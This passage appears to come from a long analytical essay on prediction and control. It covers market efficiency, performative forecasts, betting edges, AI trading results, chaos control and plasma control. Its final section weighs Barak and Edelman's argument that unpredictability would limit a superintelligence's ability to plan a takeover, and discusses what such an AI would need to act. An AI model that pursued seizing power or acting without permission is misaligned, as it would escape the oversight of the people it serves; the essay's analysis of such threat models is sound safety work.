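where a measures how strongly traders dislike risk. The left side compares the uncertainty of someone who sees only the price with that of someone who paid for the research. If ac is 0.05, the first person's variance is about 10.5 percent larger. If research becomes ten times cheaper, the difference falls to 1 percent. Grossman and Stiglitz had no general proof for other kinds of market, but their basic argument doesn't depend on the details of the model.

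AI is making research much cheaper. FutureSearch's *Can AI Forecast Stocks Through Fundamental Analysis?* puts the cost of analysing every company in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, with AI at $10,000 or more. Human experts would need at least 1,000 hours. If the model's analysis is right, share prices should reflect more information, leaving each trader less to gain.

### Forecasts that change the outcome

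Traders affect prices by acting on their forecasts. A forecast can also change an outcome when other people hear it and react. In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that this made economic forecasting impossible, since any forecast with enough authority would alter the economy. In *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) call forecasts that influence what they predict "performative". Some make themselves false, as when a report that a road is empty draws drivers to it. Others help make themselves true, as when a video site promotes the videos it expects people to watch.

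In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a public forecast can be correct even when people react to it. Suppose a forecaster publishes f and the outcome is then R(f), both measured from 0 to 1. The forecast is correct if R(f) = f, which happens where the graph of R meets the diagonal. The graph starts on or above the diagonal at the left edge and ends on or below it at the right edge, so if it has no jumps, it must meet the diagonal somewhere.

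In a bank run, more than one forecast can come true. Suppose a newspaper publishes a daily forecast of the share of a bank's customers who will try to withdraw their money. If the forecast is 20 percent or less, nobody worries and 5 percent try to withdraw. Above 20 percent, people fear the bank will run out of cash, and each extra point in the forecast raises the actual share by 3 points, up to 95 percent. Forecasts of 5 percent and 95 percent would then both be correct.

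A forecast of 27.5 percent would also be correct, but a small error in either direction would grow. If the newspaper published 28 percent, 29 percent of customers would try to withdraw. If it then used each day's result as the next day's forecast, the next results would be 32, 41, 68 and 95 percent. Starting from 27 percent, the results would instead fall back to 5 percent.

Even if the newspaper knew everything about the customers, it wouldn't know which forecast to publish, because its choice helps to determine the outcome. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore distinguish between improving accuracy by learning what people will do and improving it by steering them towards more predictable behaviour. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) reports that a forecaster can always find well-calibrated forecasts efficiently, even when the forecasts influence events,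 but warns that such forecasts aren't always desirable. For example, a forecast of 95 percent would be perfectly accurate but would ruin the bank. If many people trusted a superintelligence's forecasts, their reactions could increase its power over events.

Sometimes no public forecast can be exactly right. Suppose police guard a shop whenever the published chance of a burglary is 50 percent or more, and a burglar always breaks in when the shop is unguarded. Any forecast below 50 percent makes a burglary certain, and any forecast of 50 percent or more prevents it. The forecaster can be right only by keeping the forecast private.

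### What a modest edge is worth

Private forecasts can be very valuable to someone who bets on them. Suppose a well-calibrated forecaster's probabilities are equally often s above and s below a market price of 50 percent, so s is the forecaster's edge over the market. The earlier calculation for an AI that said 75 or 25 percent then becomes a general formula for the average confidence in events that happen:

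(0.5 + s)² + (0.5 − s)² = 0.5 + 2s².

For Alexander's three guesses at the ceiling on forecasting, s is about 14, 17 or 24 percentage points.

The engineer John Kelly worked out in 1956 how much to stake on each bet to make money grow fastest in the long run. When a contract costs 50 cents and pays $1, the best stake is a share 2s of the bettor's capital. The capital then grows on average by

1 − H(0.5 + s)

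doublings per bet. H(p) is the binary entropy, −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which measures the uncertainty about a yes-or-no event in bits. It equals 1 for a fair coin, so someone with no edge has no growth.

| Average confidence in events that happen | Edge | Best stake, as a share of capital | Bets needed to double the capital | Bets needed if each contract costs 53 cents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
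| 54% | 14 points | 28% | 17 | 27 |
| 56% | 17 points | 35% | 11 | 16 |
| 62% | 24 points | 49% | 5.5 | 7 |

At these rates, 100 bets at 50 cents would typically multiply the capital by about 58 with the smallest edge and by about 280,000 with the largest. Real bettors can't expect anything like this, because the calculation assumes they can bet any amount at the market price, without fees, on unrelated events.

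The last column shows the effect of adding 3 cents to the price of each contract. *Prediction Arena* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the gap between the buying and selling prices in prediction markets is often 2 to 5 cents, and exchanges may also charge fees. If these costs total 3 cents, a forecaster whose edge is less than 3 points can't profit, so a price can stay slightly wrong even when many people know it.

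Other traders also offer only a limited number of contracts at each price. Suppose the price starts at 50 cents and rises by 1 cent for every 1,000 contracts someone buys. A forecaster who thinks each contract is worth 64 cents can expect to make at most $980, by buying 14,000 at an average of 57 cents. That costs about $8,000, and having more money to invest wouldn't raise the expected profit. Even $980 may be too high an estimate, since the people selling at 50 cents may know something the forecaster doesn't.

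Bettors can get around this limit by betting on many events, but spreading their bets reduces risk less if the events are related. If each pair of 100 equal bets has a correlation of only 0.1, the bets spread risk no better than about nine independent ones. For example, a polling error that affects every Senate race could make all the bets on those races lose.

Bettors can also misjudge their edge. Someone who believed a 14-point edge was 28 points would stake 56 percent of their capital each time and lose about 1 percent per bet in the long run, despite making better forecasts than the market. *Beyond Forecasting* (2026) kept an AI trader's forecasts fixed and varied only its betting rules. In a small replay of past markets, better rules for choosing bets, sizing them and controlling risk clearly improved the results.

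### The best quantitative fund

The strongest evidence that someone can beat financial markets for decades comes from Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund. Institutional Investor's *Famed Medallion Fund Stretches Explanation to the Limit Professor Claims* reports that it gained an average of 66 percent a year before fees from 1988 to 2018, with no losing years. The CFA Institute puts the average annual gain at 69 percent before fees and 39 percent after. The finance professor Bradford Cornell called Medallion the ultimate counterexample to the efficient market hypothesis.

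These figures come from a book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman, and outsiders can't easily check them. *Renaissance and Citadel Tell the SEC Their Employee Funds Are Zero Percent* (Bawa, 2026) reports that Renaissance told regulators in July 2026 that independent parties value none of Medallion's assets, compared with 99 percent of the assets in its funds that accept outside money. But a United States Senate investigation provides separate evidence of very large profits. It found that 60 of the fund's option contracts made about $34.2 billion, according to FA Mag.

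Luck is a poor explanation for this record. A fund with a three in four chance of gaining each year would have about a 1 in 7,500 chance of going 31 years without a loss, so one fund among thousands might do it by luck. But that kind of luck wouldn't explain average gains of 66 percent.

Medallion probably didn't need a large edge on each trade. According to Senate testimony published by the Tax Policy Center, the Renaissance funds made more than 30 million trades a year. If each trade had a 50.1 percent chance of winning, won or lost the same amount, and was independent of the others, the expected profit for the year would be 11 times as large as its typical random variation, and a losing year would be almost impossible. Real trades are partly related, so the edge must have been somewhat larger or the risk higher.

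The size of the market limits even this fund. One million dollars growing at 66 percent a year for 31 years would become about $6.7 trillion. No fund could trade that much without moving the prices it hoped to exploit.

Using AI isn't enough to get such results. Morningstar's *Can AI predict future stock returns?* describes a study of mutual funds that used machine learning to choose shares. The funds' results were statistically indistinguishable from the market's in 25 of 26 months. They did better than funds run by people, but mainly because they traded less and so paid lower costs. The study covers an older generation of AI than the language models that trade today.

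### AI traders in 2026

More recently, Roberts (2026), in *I tested an AI startup that claimed it could beat Wall Street*, asked the company Samaya to predict the quarterly profit or revenue of 50 large companies at least a day before they announced it. Samaya's AI was closer to the actual result than the average Wall Street analyst's estimate for 40 of them. For Verizon, it predicted revenue of $34.52 billion and the analysts predicted $34.77 billion, while the actual figure was $34.31 billion.

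If Samaya's AI and the analysts were equally accurate and the companies' results were unrelated, the AI would win 40 or more times in only about 1 in 84,000 such tests. But companies beat analysts' estimates more often than they miss them, so someone who raised every estimate a little might also have done well. The AI lost to the analysts on Amazon and Google, and Samaya's chief executive said the analysts usually won on very big companies that attract a lot of private research. This fits Grossman and Stiglitz's argument that information is worth less when many traders already have it. Roberts's test didn't show whether anyone could have made money from the forecasts, because share prices may already have reflected better estimates than the published ones.

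Tests with real money have gone much worse. Zhang and colleagues gave six leading language models $10,000 each to trade on the prediction market Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Each lost between 16 and 31 percent. On Polymarket, a rival market where they could choose from far more questions, they lost only about 1 percent on average over four weeks, though one model never traded.

One model was up 15.5 percent on 6 February but finished down 20 percent. Someone who ended the test on 6 February might have concluded that the model could beat the market. Models that did more research earned no more than the others. The models tested were general ones with basic tools, and most were older than the specialised forecasters that later matched human professionals on Metaculus.

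*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) reports on two larger groups. In the first, 3,505 AI agents traded 12 joke cryptocurrencies with their users' real money for 21 days. Only 16 percent made a profit, and the median agent lost about half its starting balance. Each trade cost 2.3 percent, so buying and selling a token cost more than 4 percent.

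The second group traded mostly with pretend money at live prices. It made a profit on 41 percent of completed trades, compared with 50 percent for a similar sample of ordinary traders, and would have lost money even without fees. The agents typically borrowed enough to multiply their bets by five, whether the market was calm or volatile. Sizing bets this way can ruin even a trader whose forecasts are sound, but Barton and colleagues found no sign that either group could predict which way prices would move. Most of the agents used cheap models and followed their users' settings, so we can't infer much from these results about the best AI traders.

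The most impressive claims come from company founders. One told Astral Codex Ten that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Doubling the money nearly 16 times like this would take about 270 ideal bets with an edge of 14 points, which a system that bets on hundreds of markets a week could make. It could also have been luck. Someone making fair bets has at most a 1 in 57,000 chance of doing as well, but Kalshi has many users, and the lucky ones are the most likely to talk about their results. The same company's AI also won a forecasting contest on finance at Metaculus, however, which makes skill more likely.

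The founder didn't expect to repeat the feat, because his AI had already taken most of the easy money. Another seven months of the same growth would have produced about $114 billion. By comparison, *What We Learned About Prediction Markets From Robinhood’s Q3 Earnings* (Gouker, 2026) puts all trading on Kalshi in the third quarter of 2026 at about $142 billion.

In August 2025, FutureSearch forecast the results of every company in the S&P 500 and built a simulated portfolio that bet on shares that seemed too cheap and against those that seemed too expensive. By May 2026, it reported an annual gain of 21 percent beyond what the portfolio's market risk would explain, and a Sharpe ratio (the average extra return divided by its typical yearly variation) of 3.1.

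Over nine months, a portfolio with no real edge would do that well about once in 270 attempts. If 100 companies with no skill each ran one such portfolio, there would be a 31 percent chance that at least one did that well. The portfolio involved no real trades, so it didn't test whether the company could have bought and sold at those prices. The company's method relies on forecasts of companies' long-term profits, and nine months is too short to test those forecasts.

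### When rivals have the same tools

A trader's profit depends on knowing more than other traders do. Suppose an AI correctly gives an event a 64 percent chance when a contract that pays $1 if the event happens sells for 50 cents. With ideal betting, the AI could double its money in about 17 such bets. If rivals with slightly worse AIs push the price up to 62 cents, its forecasts would be just as accurate, but doubling its money would take about 810 bets. A trading cost of 3 cents would then wipe out the profit.

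Rivals may catch up quickly. Alexander estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. In September 2026 the investment app Public began offering ordinary users AI agents that trade on prediction markets (Grigera Naón, 2026, *Public brings AI trading agents to prediction markets with Kalshi tie-up*).

Traders who use the same AI also tend to do the same thing at the same time. In Barton and colleagues' first group, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought the same token within one hour. Late buyers paid a price that earlier buyers had already pushed up.

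An edge can last much longer if rivals can't copy it. Renaissance has been very secretive about its methods, which probably helped its Medallion fund stay ahead for three decades. An edge can also last if less skilled people keep betting. Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) reports that most users end up competing against professional traders. CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds* reports that more than half of the accounts that bet on the November 2026 elections lost money.

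In conflicts outside markets, too, a superintelligence would gain less from predicting opponents whose own AI systems were nearly as good. Even a much weaker opponent can sometimes protect itself by acting at random. In rock-paper-scissors, someone who chooses each move with equal probability will, on average, win as often as they lose against any opponent, however intelligent.

This defence works only if the weaker side knows all the possible moves. Sending security guards round at random times won't protect a company from an attacker who has found a flaw in its software that nobody else knows about.

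## Can a system control what it cannot predict?

In rock-paper-scissors, players choose their moves simultaneously and can't change them afterwards, but most practical tasks allow adjustments. Someone driving on a motorway can't predict the gusts and bumps of the next hour, but they can stay in their lane for hours because they need to predict the car's path only until their next small turn of the wheel. If they shut their eyes while the car was pointing one degree off course at 30 metres per second, it would drift sideways by half a metre every second and soon leave the lane.

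Feedback control means steering a system by measuring it repeatedly and correcting it each time. The horizon formula applies to a forecaster who measures once and then only watches, so the error keeps growing. A controller measures again before the error grows large, so it needs to forecast only until the next correction takes effect.

### Holding a chaotic system still

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) showed that very small corrections can control even a chaotic system. Such a system never settles down by itself, but it contains infinitely many repeating patterns, and it would follow any of them forever if it started exactly on it. Normally the slightest error makes the system drift away from the pattern. The method is to wait until the system comes close to the desired pattern, and then keep nudging it back.

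The logistic map, a standard example of chaos, shows how this works. It turns a number x between 0 and 1 into a new number,

r × x × (1 − x),

and then does the same to the result. When r is 3.9, the numbers jump around chaotically between about 0.095 and 0.975. But there is a fixed point at about 0.744, where the rule gives the same number back. Close to this point, each step multiplies the deviation by about −1.9, so the numbers swing from one side to the other, nearly twice as far each time.

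Suppose x is 0.7466, which is about 0.003 too high. Left alone, the deviation would exceed 0.1 within six steps. But suppose someone can change r slightly before each step. Raising r by Δr raises the next number by about 0.19 × Δr, so to cancel a deviation of d, they need

Δr = 9.97 × d.

Here that means raising r by 0.03, to 3.93. The next number is 0.74351, which is 0.00008 too low. The formula doesn't cancel the deviation completely because it approximates a slightly curved graph with a straight line. A second, much smaller change to r brings the deviation below a ten-millionth.

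If r can change by at most 0.05, the method works only when x is within about 0.005 of the fixed point. The controller does nothing until x enters that range, which takes roughly a hundred steps on average. Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues explain in *The control of chaos* (2000) that halving the largest allowed change doubles the average wait. Nudging the system towards the target from further away can shorten the wait greatly, but that requires forecasts of more than one step.

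Suppose random disturbances shift each number by up to 0.001. A forecast that started exactly at the fixed point would be useless within about eight steps. But the controller can keep x within about 0.001 of the fixed point indefinitely, so we can predict where x will be in a million steps. If an unusually large disturbance pushes x out of the controller's range, x varies chaotically again until it next comes close enough to the fixed point for control to resume.

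Engineers can use this method without knowing a system's equations, by recording how it behaves and testing how it responds to small changes. They can also choose which repeating pattern the system follows. With equally small changes to r, the logistic map could alternate between 0.359 and 0.897 instead of staying at 0.744. Ott (2006), in an encyclopedia article also called *Controlling Chaos*, explains why this choice is useful in a chemical reactor. Under suitable conditions, the reactor's average output when it runs chaotically is a weighted average of its outputs under the repeating patterns, so at least one pattern must do better than the chaos.

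Experimenters have controlled lasers, chemical reactions and heart tissue in this way. These systems are fairly small, though. Boccaletti and colleagues wrote in 2000 that controlling patterns in systems spread out in space, such as turbulent fluids, was still an open question.

### How much a controller has to measure

A controller can manage with short forecasts, but it can't manage without measurements. Near the fixed point of the logistic map, the range of possible deviations grows by a factor of 1.9 at each step, and one bit of information, or one yes-or-no answer, can at best halve it. Holding x there therefore takes at least

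log₂(1.9) = 0.93 bits per step,

or about 93 yes-or-no answers for every 100 steps. With fewer, the uncertainty grows until the controller can't tell which way to push.

This is an example of the data-rate theorem. When errors grow in several independent directions, the number of bits the controller needs per step is the sum of the base-2 logarithms of the growth factors, so factors of 1.9 and 3 require 0.93 + 1.58 = 2.51 bits. Directions in which errors shrink add nothing to the total. The basic theorem covers linear systems, but *Invariance Properties of Controlled Stochastic Nonlinear Systems under Information Constraints* (2019) notes that the same rule gives the minimum data rate for holding a nonlinear system at an equilibrium.

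Kostina, Peres and colleagues (2018), in *Exact minimum number of bits to stabilize a linear system*, proved that a single bit per step is enough whenever errors grow by a factor of less than two. Suppose the deviation lies somewhere between −C and C, and a sensor shows only whether it is positive or negative. The controller then corrects for the middle of that half. The remaining uncertainty is 1.9/2, or 0.95, times as large as before, plus any new disturbance, which can be as large as B. The uncertainty settles where

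C = 0.95C + B,

which gives C = 20B. Two bits per step would reduce this to about 1.9B, and perfect measurement would reduce it to B. So a controller needs some minimum amount of information, but beyond the first few bits, better sensors hardly improve its performance.

The original theorem assumes a perfect sensor whose information passes through a limited communication channel. *How Much Sensing Information Is Needed to Control an Unstable Linear System?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends it to noisy or distorted sensors. The measurements must carry at least the same amount of information about the growing errors, however the controller interprets them. A superintelligence might extract more from a poor sensor than people could, but it couldn't make up for information the sensor never supplied.

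A controller might be able to change the system so that controlling it takes less information. If r were 2 instead of 3.9, the logistic map's fixed point would be at 0.5, small deviations from it would disappear almost at once, and the minimum information needed to keep the system there would be zero bits.

### A spacecraft that used chaos to save fuel

In 1978 NASA launched the ISEE-3 spacecraft to study the stream of particles from the sun. It circled a point 1.5 million kilometres from the Earth, where the gravity of the Earth and sun lets a spacecraft keep pace with the Earth. Orbits there are unstable, and small errors grow by a factor of about 2.7 every 23 days, so an error of one metre would become roughly 8,000 kilometres in a year. According to eoPortal's *ISEE-3 / ICE*, 15 short engine burns, on average 82 days apart, kept the spacecraft in place for three and a half years. Together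 they changed its speed by only 30 metres per second.

NASA then decided to send the spacecraft to a comet, Giacobini-Zinner. Fanelli and Morris (1985), in *ICE Encounter Operations*, report that it didn't have enough fuel to get there unaided. The flight director, Robert Farquhar, planned a looping route that passed the Moon five times. A slight change in how a spacecraft approaches the Moon greatly changes the direction in which it leaves, so controllers could choose between very different routes with small burns. The last pass, about 120 kilometres above the surface, raised the spacecraft's speed from about 4,800 to 8,000 kilometres per hour and sent it away from the Earth and Moon. Further burns corrected its course after astronomers updated their estimate of the comet's orbit, and in September 1985 the spacecraft became the first to fly past a comet.

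When NASA planned this, the spacecraft could still change its speed by about 310 metres per second, out of an original 430. Ott writes that it had only a small amount of fuel left, which makes the saving sound more dramatic than it was. The mission depended on prediction as well as control. Farquhar's team had to calculate the route years in advance, which they could do because the laws of gravity are well known and errors took weeks to grow.

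### Controlling plasma

A tokamak is an experimental fusion machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, an extremely hot gas, in a ring. Nobody can predict the plasma's turbulent motion in detail, and *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning* (2025) notes that instabilities can grow within milliseconds. Yet for decades, automatic systems have held plasmas in place by measuring the magnetic field and rapidly adjusting the currents in the surrounding coils. They mainly need to track a few summary quantities, such as the plasma's position, shape and total current.

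In 2022 Jonas Degrave and colleagues reported in *Nature* that a neural network could control the plasma in a tokamak. They trained it in a simulator, then used it to adjust the 19 coils of a real tokamak in Switzerland 10,000 times a second. It produced several plasma shapes and held two separate plasmas in the machine at once. In 2024 Jaemin Seo and colleagues used another learned system to avoid an instability that can tear the plasma's magnetic structure. Their system could forecast the instability only about 300 milliseconds ahead, but that was enough time to prevent it.

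Researchers have since worked on learned controllers for other machines. *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026), for example, deals with keeping the plasma at the right height in a Chinese tokamak. Older controllers could already hold a plasma, so these results show only that learning can make control more flexible. Most of the computing happens beforehand, in training. During the experiment, Degrave's network had to respond within a ten-thousandth of a second, which left no time for elaborate reasoning.

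### How pinball players avoid chaos

Skilled pinball players keep the ball away from the bumpers largely by stopping it before each shot. When it rolls down to a flipper, they hold the flipper up so that the ball comes to rest against it. The ball ends up in nearly the same place wherever it came from, so earlier errors don't carry over. The players then have to predict only one short shot up a ramp at a time.

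A player who loses the ball on one shot in 200 makes 200 shots per ball on average. A player who loses it on one shot in 2,000 makes ten times as many and probably scores about ten times as much, even though neither can predict anything beyond the next shot.

Heninger argues that people can't plan a consistently good strategy if they can't predict what will happen. That is true while a pinball is among the bumpers, but Heninger's description of professional play shows that it isn't true of the whole game. Heninger also points out that some ramps release extra balls after a player has used them a few times, and guesses that the designers wanted to bring back the chaos. A player's methods for avoiding chaos may therefore stop working if the environment is controlled by someone who wants them to fail.

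### Other ways to manage without good forecasts

People often have to choose a plan they can't correct later, but they can still pick one that doesn't depend much on the forecast. Suppose a farmer can plant a thirsty crop that earns $100,000 in a wet year and loses $40,000 in a dry one, or a hardy crop that earns $50,000 either way. The thirsty crop is better on average only if the chance of a wet year is above about 64 percent. If forecasters disagree about whether the chance is 30 or 60 percent, the farmer can plant the hardy crop without waiting for them to agree.

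If half of all years are wet, a farmer who always knew in advance whether a year would be wet would earn $75,000 a year on average, compared with $50,000 from the safe, hardy crop. Better forecasts would still help, but a farmer with no forecast can earn two-thirds as much as one with perfect forecasts.

Trying many options on a small scale can also make up for poor forecasts. A bakery that can't predict which of 20 new recipes will sell can make a small batch of each. If each recipe independently has a 10 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 88 percent. A baker with better judgment, whose recipes each had a 20 percent chance, would need only ten to do about as well. This approach works badly when results take years, as in clinical trials, or when a single failure would be a disaster.

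A more drastic option is to rebuild the environment so that it becomes predictable. Ott and colleagues mention making a large and perhaps costly change to a chaotic system, but set it aside because they were interested in small corrections. Factories often make such changes. A robot that picks parts out of a jumbled bin has to work out how each part is lying. If a machine delivers every part in the same position, a much simpler robot can repeat one movement. Similarly, a grower who can heat a greenhouse doesn't need to know the date of the last frost.

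People built much of the regularity in modern life in this way. A superintelligence could extend it to places where people haven't, but only if it had the materials, the machinery, and either permission or enough power to act without permission.

### What limits control

Feedback has to be fast enough to correct an error before it grows too large. When a one-metre broomstick is balanced upright on someone's hand, a small tilt takes about 0.26 seconds to grow by a factor of 2.7. For a 15-centimetre pencil, it takes only 0.1 seconds. People need about 0.2 seconds to react to what they see. In that time the broomstick's tilt roughly doubles, but the pencil's grows sevenfold, which is why most people can learn to balance a broomstick but not a pencil. A simple machine with a fast camera can balance the pencil because it reacts sooner.

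*History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits* (Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis, 1994) describes a partial remedy for slow controllers: calculating each correction one or more cycles before it is due. But this makes the controller depend on prediction again. Suppose someone can measure x in the logistic map to within 0.0001, but each correction takes effect seven steps after the measurement. By then the error has grown by a factor of 1.9⁷, or about 89, to roughly 0.009, which is outside the range of 0.005 in which the corrections work.

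A controller also needs uninterrupted access to the system. Suppose it has kept x within a billionth of the fixed point for a million steps. If someone disconnects it, the deviation will exceed 0.1 about 30 steps later. Controlling an unstable system therefore has hardly any lasting effect unless the controller has also changed the system itself.

Even with good measurements and a sound plan, a controller may lack the means to act. The ISEE-3 spacecraft came back near the Earth in 2014, and a private team got NASA's permission to try to return it to its old orbit. They could command it and had worked out the necessary burns, but when they tried to change its speed by 7 metres per second, they managed only about 0.15. NASA's *ISEE-3/ICE* attributes this to a probable lack of nitrogen, the gas that forced fuel into the thrusters.

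### Why weather control remains weak

If tiny disturbances can change the weather, people might be able to steer it by making tiny changes deliberately. ThatsMaths' *Can We Control the Weather?* (2022) describes a test of this idea in a toy model that switches irregularly between two patterns of flow. Two Japanese scientists kept the model in the pattern they had chosen by making very small changes.

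The real atmosphere is much harder to steer. A small push made ten days before a storm might grow a thousandfold, but so would the errors in the forecast. If the push is smaller than those errors, whatever forecasters failed to measure will usually affect the storm more than the push does. Forecasts are better a day or two before the storm, but by then a push has little time to grow, so it has to be enormous. Even with perfect efficiency, accelerating still air to one metre per second over a square 500 kilometres on a side would take about as much energy as a large power station produces in two weeks.

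Cloud seeding avoids some of this cost by using very cold droplets already in the cloud. Aircraft or ground stations release particles, usually of silver iodide, on which the droplets can freeze and then fall as snow or rain. This works only if the cloud contains suitable droplets. In 2024 the US Government Accountability Office reported that estimates of the extra rain or snow ranged from 0 to 20 percent. The effect is hard to measure because nobody can observe what the same cloud would have done without seeding.

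From 1962 to 1983, the American government also tried to weaken hurricanes by seeding them, in a project called Stormfury. Winds fell after some attempts. But researchers later found that hurricanes contain too few of the droplets that seeding requires, and that unseeded hurricanes often weaken in the same way.

A superintelligence could probably do better. If it measured the atmosphere ten times more accurately, it could in principle steer the weather with pushes about ten times weaker. It would still need instruments and equipment across much of the globe, and would have to keep using them to stay in control.

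## Would a superintelligence's advantage fade in long plans, and would that make it safe?

In a 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman argue that the world is too unpredictable for an AI to plan a takeover years in advance, and that people with good AI tools could therefore hold their own against an AI with ambitions of its own. Some stories about AI taking power assume that the AI can work out years ahead how people will respond to each of its moves, and that they will notice the plan only once it has succeeded. These stories assume the AI would not need to revise its plan along the way, as anyone trying to steer the weather would have to do every day.

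### Why long plans might reward intelligence less

Barak and Edelman accept that AI may one day far outperform today's humans in many fields. They divide goals by how soon anyone can judge the result. Designing a cheap bridge that can carry a given amount of traffic is a short-term goal, because engineers can test the design before building it. Making a company as valuable as possible in ten years is a long-term goal, and so is taking over the world, because nobody can be sure a strategy for either is good until someone has tried it.

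Their argument starts from the prediction horizon, beyond which even the cleverest forecaster does no better than a simple baseline. Intelligence should therefore help most in work that gives results soon. They expect an AI engineer to be far better than an unaided human engineer, but an AI chief executive to have little or no advantage over a human.

They conclude that people could resist an AI with long-term goals. Such an AI would have to defeat future people who have excellent short-term AI systems to write their software, find its security flaws and check their plans. If both sides have similar tools and planning far ahead gives little advantage, neither side has a decisive lead.

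Barak and Edelman imagine two rival companies, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and a human can follow that reasoning and check whether the share goes up. If an AI chief executive planned better than people, it would choose strategies with no short explanation, like a chess program that gives up its queen because of thousands of possible continuations. The board would have to trust it blindly for years. Barak and Edelman doubt that a sensible board would agree to this, or that such elaborate strategies would survive real-world surprises.

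The claim that intelligence matters less at longer range needs a qualification. Suppose people's forecasts start with one-sixteenth of the baseline's error, an AI's forecasts start with one-sixteenth of people's error, and both errors double every year until they reach the baseline's.

| Years ahead | People's error, as a share of the baseline's | AI's error | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 0.4% | 6 points |
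| 2 | 25% | 2% | 23 points |
| 4 | 100% | 6% | 94 points |
| 6 | 100% | 25% | 75 points |
| 8 | 100% | 100% | none |

The AI's lead is largest after four years, when people's forecasts become useless. It disappears only when the AI's forecasts become useless too. Barak and Edelman allow for something like this, since they cite Tetlock's advice that forecasters work on questions that are neither easy nor hopeless. They seem to assume that the main decisions of companies and countries involve questions that are hopeless for anyone to predict. Whether that is true depends on how fast errors grow. If errors doubled every month instead of every year, the same 16-fold improvement would give the AI four extra months instead of four extra years.

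### Doctors and chief executives

Barak and Edelman cite scores from the tests that Swedish men took when they entered the army. Ernesto Dal Bó and colleagues had matched these scores to the men's later jobs. The average score is 5, and the standard deviation is about 2.

| Occupation | Average cognitive score | Annual earnings (thousand kronor) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 7.4 | 640 |
| Economists | 7.0 | 530 |
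| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 568 |
| Heads of firms with 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 1,926 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 802 |
| Heads of firms with 25 to 249 employees | 6.2 | 1,046 |
| Mayors | 6.2 | 679 |
| Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees | 5.8 | 675 |

Heads of large firms earned three times as much as doctors but scored lower. If quick thinking were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to score in the top 0.1 percent, about three standard deviations above average. They also think companies paying so much would choose cleverer people if that improved results.

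The test's top score is 9, only two standard deviations above average, so it couldn't have shown leaders to be three above. Still, the 6.7 for heads of large firms is well below 9, so Swedish firms clearly weren't choosing their leaders by test scores alone. But leaders' scores also rise with firm size, from 5.8 to 6.7, even though running a larger firm presumably involves longer plans and more people. The gap between heads of large firms and lawyers is only 0.1. Doctors stand out more, perhaps because medical schools select students by grades.

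AI Impacts offers another explanation. If chief executives also need charisma, and people with both traits are hard to find, firms will accept less intelligence in return for more charisma. As a rough calculation, if success as a chief executive depended equally on ten unrelated traits, including intelligence, and firms always chose the best one person in a thousand, those people would average only about 1.1 standard deviations above the mean in intelligence. That is not far from the 0.85 in the Swedish data. Yet by assumption, every extra unit of intelligence would still make a chief executive better. Someone who was average in the other nine traits but ten standard deviations above average in intelligence would perform as well as the best person in about 1,300.

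Nobody knows whether strengths add up so neatly, or whether the pattern would continue so far beyond the human range. Barak and Edelman think it wouldn't. They argue that computers past a fairly low threshold are universal, meaning each can in principle run any program another can. Beyond that threshold, they say, total resources matter more than the cleverness of a single unit. They make a similar argument about people, who are no cleverer than their ancestors but achieve far more by combining their knowledge. But one universal computer may take a million years to do what another does in a second, and an AI could also combine the work of many copies of itself.

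Other data show that greater intelligence still helps at the top of the human range, at least in some careers. Kaj Sotala's *How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* cites a study that followed American children in the top 1 percent for ability into adulthood. In the lowest quarter of this group, 3.8 percent later held a patent, compared with 7.5 percent in the highest quarter and 19 percent of a separate group chosen as the top one in 10,000. But patents come mostly from science and engineering, where Barak and Edelman expect intelligence to matter most.

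### Smaller gains are still gains

AI Impacts thinks Barak and Edelman's argument has some merit but doubts its conclusion. Even when nobody can predict details, people still need good rules of thumb, which can be very hard to find. Intelligence is still somewhat useful in chaotic situations, so the argument suggests that an AI's lead would be smaller than expected but doesn't show that it would be close to zero.

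Investing is a good example. Nobody can reliably predict share prices over the next 20 years, and most professionals do worse than someone who cheaply buys a little of everything. But the first fund that let ordinary people do this opened only in 1976, more than three centuries after stock markets began. An investor clever enough to find this rule in 1900 could have used it for decades without forecasting share prices. However, other people can easily copy a simple rule once they know about it, which supports Barak and Edelman's view.

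Small advantages also compound over long periods without anyone planning that far ahead. If two companies start out the same size, and one makes slightly better everyday decisions and so grows 1% a month while the other doesn't grow, it will be 3.3 times as large after ten years. An AI chief executive might therefore win a ten-year contest just by being a little better at one-month problems.

A reader of Barak and Edelman's essay pointed out that an AI needs only one long plan that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to show that no such plan exists. Another reader objected to how they divide jobs into long-term and short-term, because scientists sometimes pursue an idea for decades before they know whether it will work, while many politicians and chief executives think mainly about the next election or the next quarter's results.

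### Does the argument prove too much?

A simpler argument, that plans require predictions and many systems are chaotic, doesn't show that a superintelligence couldn't plan well enough to overpower humanity. It would equally imply that people couldn't plan well enough to eradicate smallpox or land on the Moon, which they have done.

The argument avoids this result only if people have already found most of the world's useful regularities, so that what remains is mostly unpredictable. Barak and Edelman need only the narrower claim that the best human leaders already use nearly everything that is predictable about companies and countries. They can accept that much remains to be discovered in physics or medicine.

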